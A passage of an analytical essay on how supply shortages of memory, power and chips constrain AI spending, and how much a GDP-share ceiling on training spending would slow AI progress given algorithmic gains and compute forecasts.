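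Memory is scarcer. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked next to the processor so that data can move quickly. According to Epoch AI, HBM made up 63 percent of the cost of AI chip components at the end of 2025, compared with 13 percent for the processors. HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory in ordinary computers and servers, and making more of it leaves less factory capacity for the ordinary kind.

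Prices have risen as a result. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that contract prices for server DRAM rose 64 percent in the second half of 2025 and would rise about another 270 percent in 2026. Together, those increases would make the same memory about six times as expensive. In May, TrendForce (2026) forecast that worldwide DRAM revenue would quadruple in 2026 to $619 billion.

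Memory supply responds slowly to demand. In November 2025 DRAM makers planned to raise their capex by only 14 percent in 2026, to $61 billion, according to TrendForce's *Memory Industry to Maintain Cautious CapEx in 2026* (2025). They have probably raised those plans since, but a new factory takes years to build. TrendForce expects the supply of server memory and HBM, measured in bits, to grow 27 percent in 2027, with help from new factories in the second half of the year, but it still expects the gap between DRAM supply and demand to widen that year.

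A 27 percent increase in memory is far below the 2.5-fold growth in AI computing of recent years. Computing can grow faster than memory, because designers can use less memory for each unit of computation and cloud companies can outbid phone and laptop makers for it, but neither adjustment can go on forever.

### Waiting for electricity

Power is another source of delay. Van Nieuwerburgh calls it the main constraint on large training sites in many places, because connecting to the grid and getting permits can take several years. Epoch AI notes that the largest US power plants have taken two to six years to build.

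If all 183 gigawatts in the Brookings projection ran continuously, they would use as much electricity as about 156 million average homes, which is more than the number of households in the US. This estimate uses Van Nieuwerburgh's benchmark that a site drawing 200 megawatts uses as much electricity as 170,000 average homes.

Companies would also have to build faster. Completing 183 gigawatts in eight years means averaging 23 gigawatts a year. In March 2026 the US had about 36 gigawatts under construction, which is a pace of 12 to 18 gigawatts a year if a site takes two to three years to complete. The projection also includes many sites that companies have announced but not started, and some may never open.

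The cost of power is unlikely to limit spending. Power infrastructure accounts for about $0.4 billion of the $8.2 billion cost of a 200-megawatt site, so tripling its price would make the site only 10 percent more expensive. Developers can easily afford to buy their own generators or outbid other customers for power, but they have much more trouble getting the equipment and permits in time.

Late deliveries already affect the spending figures. In October 2026 Microsoft lowered its planned capex for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion because other companies delivered capacity late. The reduction was only 3 percent, and Microsoft will presumably spend the money once the capacity is ready.

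Delays can also cause financial trouble. An SPV has to pay interest whether or not its data centre has electricity and chips. As Van Nieuwerburgh points out, lenders could lose money if hardware or power arrives too late, even if demand for AI stays strong. A shortage of new data centres would let owners of finished ones charge higher rents.

### Higher spending without more computing

When supply can't grow quickly, extra spending pushes up prices instead. TrendForce's forecasts show how large the effect could be. In August it expected cloud companies' capex to rise 50 percent in 2027 and memory's share of it to rise from 47 to 68 percent. For every $100 of capex in 2026:

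| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | $47 | $102 |
| Everything else | $53 | $48 |
| Total | $100 | $150 |

Spending on memory would rise to 2.17 times its previous level. That is more than the entire increase in total spending, so spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power equipment, would fall by 9 percent. If the companies received only 27 percent more memory, in line with supply, its average price would rise by 71 percent (2.17 ÷ 1.27 = 1.71).

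These shares for memory look too high. Google spent about 65 percent of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure on servers and networking equipment, and the rest on data centres. Memory could not take 68 percent of such a budget, because servers contain many other parts. But even if memory's share rose much less, part of the growth in capex would reflect higher prices rather than more equipment. TrendForce says cloud companies may have to increase their capex just to buy the number of AI chips they had planned, or else put less memory in each system.

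Epoch AI reports that performance per dollar has improved 49 percent a year, which suggests that better chips have offset the rising prices so far. But that measure leaves out the ordinary memory and storage that companies buy for their servers, and an average over three years can hide a recent change.

When shortages raise prices, AI spending as a share of GDP also becomes a poor measure of how much of the economy's resources AI is using. If a memory maker charges six times as much for the same product, its customers spend more, but the company needs no more workers or materials. The extra money is profit, which the company's owners can spend or invest elsewhere.

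### What a government could buy at cost

Nvidia's margins are another reason a dollar of spending buys fewer chips than it could. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the chip's selling price at $30,000 to $40,000. A government that could buy the chips at production cost would get about five or six times as many for the same money.

The saving on a whole data centre is much smaller. Epoch AI's cost estimate leaves out research, software and networking, and Nvidia probably earns less on complete systems than on single chips. A 200-megawatt site needs about 1,170 racks of chips, which cost roughly $4.7 billion of the site's $8.2 billion at $4 million each. If 75 percent of the price of the racks is Nvidia's gross margin, buying them at production cost would save $3.5 billion:

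$8.2 billion − 0.75 × $4.7 billion ≈ $4.7 billion

The government would then get about 1.75 times as much computing for its money. But it would also have to pay for the research behind the next generation of chips. Nvidia expects operating expenses of about $11 billion next quarter, on revenue of $130 billion and a gross margin of 71 to 72 percent, according to secwatch.observer. A price that covered production and these expenses would be about 37 percent of the current one, and the government would get about 1.6 times as much computing. Lower margins for memory makers could increase the gain.

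A budget of one percent of GDP could therefore buy as much computing as 1.6 percent of GDP does at market prices. That would help a government, but chips improving at the rate Epoch AI estimates would provide as large a gain in a little over a year.

The government would also run out of chips to buy. Epoch AI estimates that the components of all the AI chips from four major designers cost about $53 billion in 2025. One percent of US GDP is $330 billion, more than six times as much. Even if production has tripled since then, no government could spend the whole budget on chips at cost in a single year. It could take chips that private companies had planned to buy, but this would not increase the total supply. Forcing prices down would also give manufacturers less reason to build new factories.

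### A percentage or a speed limit?

Physical shortages don't support a ceiling at any particular share of GDP. In the lead-time table, a developer investing around $300 billion needs new chip factories. That happens to be almost exactly one percent of US GDP, but the figure depends on the capacity of existing factories and the price of chips. As manufacturers build more factories, the threshold will rise whether or not GDP grows.

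Limited supply makes a training run costing one percent of GDP very difficult in the next few years. A 100-day run at that cost needs a cluster worth about $4.8 trillion. At $41 billion per gigawatt, the cluster would draw nearly 120 gigawatts, about two-thirds of all the capacity US companies would complete by 2032 under the Brookings projection.

Of these constraints, only saving and investment are directly tied to GDP. They suggest that the AI industry could take perhaps 9 percent of US GDP before it met limits that no peacetime boom has overcome.

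The supply figures are more useful for estimating how fast spending can grow than for finding a ceiling. If the computing power of new chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much each year, spending on chips grows about 1.7-fold a year (2.5 ÷ 1.49). That is close to the 60 percent growth in capex that TrendForce forecasts for 2027, but only about half the 3.5-fold growth in the cost of training runs. The GATE model represents this limit on the speed of growth through adjustment costs.

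Training runs can grow faster than the industry for a while if developers give them a larger share of their chips. In 2025 Epoch AI thought this could keep training computation growing fivefold a year for another one or two years. After that, the cost of runs could grow only about as fast as spending on chips. If a run cost $1 billion at the end of 2026 and the cost of runs then grew 1.7-fold a year, it would reach one percent of US GDP in about 2038 or 2039, instead of 2031. The date would be earlier if one developer gained control of a much larger share of the world's chips, and later if lenders withdrew for a few years, as they did from American railroads after 1873.

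## How much would a ceiling slow AI progress?

If spending on the largest training run could grow only as fast as GDP, its compute would grow about 1.4- or 1.5-fold a year instead of fivefold. How much this slowed AI would depend mostly on how the ceiling affected algorithmic progress, which it wouldn't limit directly. AI might advance at anywhere from a fifth to three-quarters of its present pace.

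### What keeps growing

Suppose a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computation each year, close to the rate Hao and Merrill used, and GDP grows 3 percent a year after inflation. At the ceiling, computation then grows each year by a factor of

1.35 × 1.03 ≈ 1.39

At this rate, a tenfold increase in computation takes seven years, compared with 17 months at the recent rate of fivefold a year. Using Epoch AI's newer estimate of 1.49-fold a year for chips, computation grows 1.53-fold a year, and a tenfold increase takes a little over five years.

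According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. Once spending reached the ceiling, another 10,000-fold increase would take more than 20 years at the faster rate and nearly 28 years at the slower one.

Chips might also improve more slowly. Chip companies pay for new designs and factories out of their sales, so if AI spending stopped outgrowing the economy, their research budgets probably would stop outgrowing it too. But weaker demand would also put pressure on Nvidia's profit margins, which could lower chip prices. Even if those margins disappeared, each dollar would buy about 1.6 times as much computing, a one-time gain equal to less than a year and a half of growth at the ceiling.

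### Better algorithms

Better training methods and data let developers train an equally capable model with less computation. Researchers multiply the computation in a training run by this gain in efficiency to get its "effective computation". If efficiency triples, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP produces a model as capable as one that took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP before.

Central estimates of the yearly gain range from about 1.6-fold to tenfold. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts it at about 1.6-fold when data and model size stay the same. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates 3.5-fold, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.9 to 37. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports four- to eightfold, also with wide intervals. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho guesses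 tenfold and gives an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figures, 16- to 60-fold. They measure how quickly developers reduce the training compute needed to match an earlier model's abilities. Developers who are catching up can train on a leading model's outputs, so these figures probably overstate how fast the best models improve.

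The table combines these estimates with computation growing 5-fold before the ceiling and 1.39-fold after it. The last column compares how often effective computation would grow tenfold.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Effective computation per year, before | Effective computation per year, after | Pace after, as a share of pace before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 8-fold | 2.2-fold | 38% |
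| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 17.5-fold | 4.9-fold | 55% |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 50-fold | 14-fold | 67% |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | 80- to 300-fold | 22- to 83-fold | 71% to 78% |

The faster algorithms improve, the less a ceiling would slow AI progress. But the table assumes that algorithms would improve just as fast after spending reached the ceiling as before.

### Do better algorithms need more computing?

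There are two reasons to doubt that assumption. Researchers need compute to test new ideas, so slower growth in research compute could slow discovery. And some improvements help more in larger runs, so a developer loses these extra gains once its runs no longer grow quickly.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the second possibility in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with individual improvements removed and measured how much more computation they needed. Together, the improvements they tested this way raised efficiency less than tenfold.

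They then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as training runs get larger, even without new inventions.

When they extended these results to the scale of 2023 models, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain since the LSTM. Measured logarithmically, 88 percent of that gain came from the switch to transformers and a better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more data. The benefits of both changes depend on scale, so much of what looked like a steady stream of discoveries may have come from growing budgets.

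These results are suggestive, but the largest model tested had only 29 million parameters, and Ho points out that the conclusions rely on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude in computation. Ho also thinks better data explains much of the progress. One example is distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97 percent of the original model's abilities while using 3 percent of the computation.

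Recent progress also suggests that AI can improve without much larger training runs. Ho notes that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training computation. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. But developers' total computing budgets grew rapidly throughout this period, so this progress doesn't show what would happen if research compute stopped growing too.

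In the worst case, algorithmic progress would slow by the same proportion as growth in computation, and overall AI progress would fall to about a fifth of its previous pace.

How much a ceiling would slow AI progress depends heavily on which spending it covers. If it covers only the final training run, as Cotra's cap does, a developer could keep increasing its research compute and discovering better algorithms. A ceiling on the whole industry's spending would slow both the growth of research compute and the discovery of better algorithms.

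### How long would the delays be?

Whitfill and colleagues estimate how many years a slowdown in computing would delay AI progress. They measure progress by an AI model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

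In the model, a tenfold increase in effective computation makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. Algorithmic efficiency grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of research compute. If training and research compute both grow half as fast, algorithmic efficiency also grows half as fast, and so does the time horizon.

To check the first step, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share nearly the same training methods, so most of the difference between them comes from computation. The time horizon rose with computation roughly as the theory predicts, although the gains seemed to level off a little for the largest models. The researchers call the result consistent with their theory but not decisive.

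Whitfill and colleagues based the slowdown on OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. Under those projections, OpenAI's computing grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. They assumed that the growth rate for 2029 to 2030 would continue after 2030, and that chips would keep improving as they had since 2018.

Under these assumptions, AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins. If a milestone is one year away when progress slows to a quarter of its earlier speed, it arrives three years late, and one that is two years away arrives six years late.

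The delays get longer if returns diminish. When Whitfill and colleagues assumed that each increase in computation adds less than the one before, the delay before AI could complete week-long tasks with 50 percent reliability grew from two years to seven. Including human researchers made little difference, since halving the growth of computing still slowed the time horizon's growth by about 45 percent, compared with 50 percent without them.

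The same model can estimate the effect of a ceiling, although OpenAI's projections are not based on a share of GDP. In the historical data, OpenAI's computing and the time horizon grew at almost the same rate. If computing grew only 1.39-fold a year, both would double every 25 months, which is about three and a half times as long as the seven-month doubling time that METR found for the time horizon.

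The projected slowdown can't be tested yet because it doesn't begin until 2028. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that computing, rather than labour, limits the discovery of better algorithms. They acknowledge that their forecasts would fail if AI systems could speed up research enough without more computing.

### Could AI researchers make up for it?

If AI systems did the work of AI researchers, a developer could do more research without hiring anyone. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more or smarter AI researchers, who would find still better algorithms. People who expect this loop to speed itself up call the result a software intelligence explosion.

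The version of Whitfill and colleagues' model with human researchers shows what this would take. It uses earlier estimates for OpenAI, which imply that in the long run

growth in efficiency = *r* × (0.33 × growth in research compute + 0.67 × growth in research labour)

The growth rates are logarithmic. The returns to research, *r*, are about 0.95, so when both inputs grow at the same rate, efficiency grows almost as fast as they do.

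Suppose OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year before the ceiling, as Epoch AI estimates, and 3 percent a year after it. If AI takes over the research, the amount of labour depends instead on the number of chips and how efficiently they run AI researchers. Suppose this running efficiency improves as fast as training efficiency does. The formula then gives these long-run rates:

| | Computation per year | Algorithmic efficiency per year | Effective computation per year | Pace |
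|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ceiling, human researchers | 5-fold | 2.2-fold | 11-fold | 100% |
| At the ceiling, human researchers | 1.39-fold | 1.13-fold | 1.6-fold | 19% |
| At the ceiling, AI researchers | 1.39-fold | 2.4-fold | 3.3-fold | 49% |

In this example, automation returns algorithmic progress to slightly above its old rate, but overall progress recovers to only about half its old rate because training runs still grow slowly.

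The outcome is very sensitive to *r*. If *r* is above about 1.5 (so that 0.67 × *r* is greater than 1), each improvement leads to a larger one, and progress accelerates even without more chips. According to Epoch AI, published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1 and are very uncertain. Some assume that efficiency improves only threefold a year. If the true rate is tenfold, those estimates should be about twice as high, which would raise an estimate of 0.95 above the 1.5 threshold.

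However, gains that depend on scale would weaken the loop. AI researchers might find a method that works much better in very large runs, but a developer at the ceiling couldn't afford them. Ho considers this a plausible bottleneck, though automated researchers might find ways around it.

Coordination could be another limit. Phil Trammell, in a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, argues that difficulty dividing work and combining the results may hold back even millions of virtual researchers. Adding a million researchers helps little if most have to wait for the same experiment.

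Some evidence from 2026 suggests that AI is already speeding up software work. Jaeho Lee and Thomas Kwa examined contributions to the code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The share of working days on which contributors added code that would normally take very high effort rose from about 2 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8 percent a year later. This is a large increase, but programming is only one part of AI research. OpenAI's computing budget was also growing rapidly, so the result doesn't show that AI labour can replace additional computing.

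### What a higher ceiling changes in Cotra's model

Raising Cotra's cap from 1 to 10 percent of GDP has no effect at first, because spending isn't yet high enough for the cap to matter. On her path, spending reaches 1 percent in about 2042. With the higher cap it would continue to rise and reach 10 percent in about 2050. From then on, the largest run would have ten times as much computation as under the original cap, and never more than that. (In the full model, where spending slows near the cap, the difference appears a little earlier.)

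A factor of ten is small compared with the uncertainty about how much computation transformative AI needs. Cotra estimated in six ways how much it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020. Most of them start from a comparison with the human brain, and three differ in the "horizon", which is roughly how long a model has to act before anyone can tell how well it did.

| Basis of the estimate | Median computation required | Cotra's weight |
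|---|---|---|
| A human brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Brain-sized model, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Brain-sized model, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Brain-sized model, horizon of hours to decades | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |
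| All animal brains over the course of evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that even as much computation as evolution performed would not be enough. The medians span 13 orders of magnitude, and each estimate also has a wide range.

Cotra's results give a rough idea of how much each tenfold increase in effective computation matters. The probability that a developer can afford the required computation rises from about 8 percent in 2030 to 46 percent in 2050. Over those 20 years, larger budgets, cheaper chips and better algorithms together raise effective computation by 6 to 7.5 factors of ten, so each factor adds five or six percentage points on average. Raising the spending cap tenfold, to 10 percent of GDP, would therefore increase the 2050 probability from 46 to at most about 52 percent.

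In the model, economic growth and better chips and algorithms take about four years to raise effective computation tenfold after 2050. A cap ten times as high would therefore make a given level of computation available about four years sooner. It would save more time late in the century, because Cotra also assumed limits on how far chips and algorithms can improve.

Spending would reach a lower cap sooner. It would reach 0.1 percent of GDP in about 2035, so a cap at that level could reduce the computation available throughout the 2040s.

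### The forecasting tournament

The path of spending before it reaches the cap can matter more than the cap, as Hadshar's comparison of Cotra's inputs with forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and included 80 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting events) and 89 experts on existential risks. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of the questions that correspond to Cotra's inputs.

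| | Cotra | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Most expensive training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for spending to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the computation required | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance that the required computation is affordable by 2050 | About 46% | About 20% |

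The 20 percent figure comes from putting all the tournament's inputs into Cotra's model and keeping her estimates of the computation required. The superforecasters' most conservative inputs give 7 percent, and their most aggressive ones give 32 percent. The median date for transformative AI moves from 2050 to about 2090.

Slower growth in spending is the largest single reason for the difference. If the cost of the most expensive training run doubled every 8.4 years from $35 million, it would reach about $300 million in 2050 and $19 billion in 2100, less than a hundredth of Cotra's cap for that year. Spending would stay below the cap for the rest of the century, so raising the cap would have no effect in that period.

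The superforecasters' short-term predictions were much too low. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 for about $40 million, so training costs had probably passed the median forecast for the end of 2024 before the tournament finished. Grok 4 cost about $450 million to train in 2025, more than the median forecast for 2050. Cotra's forecast for 2025 came much closer.

The 20 percent figure deserves little weight as a prediction, though the forecasts are useful for testing how sensitive Cotra's model is. Hadshar found that many forecasters had just estimated current costs and applied a modest multiplier. They gave little attention to unreleased models, although the question included them. They had some excuse, because the tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and OpenAI hadn't yet announced GPT-4.

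The superforecasters themselves gave transformative AI only a 3.75 percent chance by 2070, while Cotra's model gives about 35 percent with their inputs. For their forecast, the tournament defined transformative AI as growth of more than 15 percent in world output in one year. Many of the superforecasters would probably have rejected the model's other assumptions.

Hadshar also chose a personal set of inputs, in which spending starts at $650 million in 2025 and doubles every three years, and algorithms improve faster than Cotra expected. These inputs gave a 53 percent chance by 2050, higher than Cotra's result despite the slower growth in spending.

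### Kokotajlo's objection

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had reviewed the comparison, objected that it left out the most important input, the amount of computation required. Changing only Cotra's estimate of that amount to one he considered reasonable would move the median date to around 2030. A high enough estimate could make the date arbitrarily late.

Hadshar agreed that this input was more subjective and mattered more, but replied that the others were still important for anyone who accepted Cotra's requirements. Under those requirements, the tournament's inputs delay the median by 40 years. Another commenter noted that the same inputs would also delay Kokotajlo's date, because spending hardly grows in the tournament's forecasts.

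The objection applies even more strongly to the ceiling. If transformative AI needs 10²⁸ FLOP, training compute growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would reach that in less than two years, long before spending hit any ceiling. If it needs 10⁴¹ FLOP, a tenfold higher ceiling would help very little. The level of the ceiling matters most if transformative AI needs slightly more compute than developers can afford when spending reaches the ceiling.

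That point may be further up the range than Cotra expected. If spending kept growing at its recent rate, it would reach one percent of US GDP in about 2031, though supply problems could delay this. A training run costing that much would use roughly 10³¹ FLOP. If algorithms had become three times as efficient every year since 2020, the run would be equivalent to nearly 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is how Cotra measures compute. That is above the medians of four of her six estimates, and those four have 65 percent of the total weight.

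The next median, 10³⁸ FLOP, would then be a factor of about 55 away. With spending at the ceiling, developers would need about 12 years to cover that distance through better chips and GDP growth alone, or about three years if algorithms also kept improving threefold a year. Cotra expected algorithms to improve more slowly than that, partly because progress on narrow tasks that researchers can optimise for directly may not carry over to training a transformative model.
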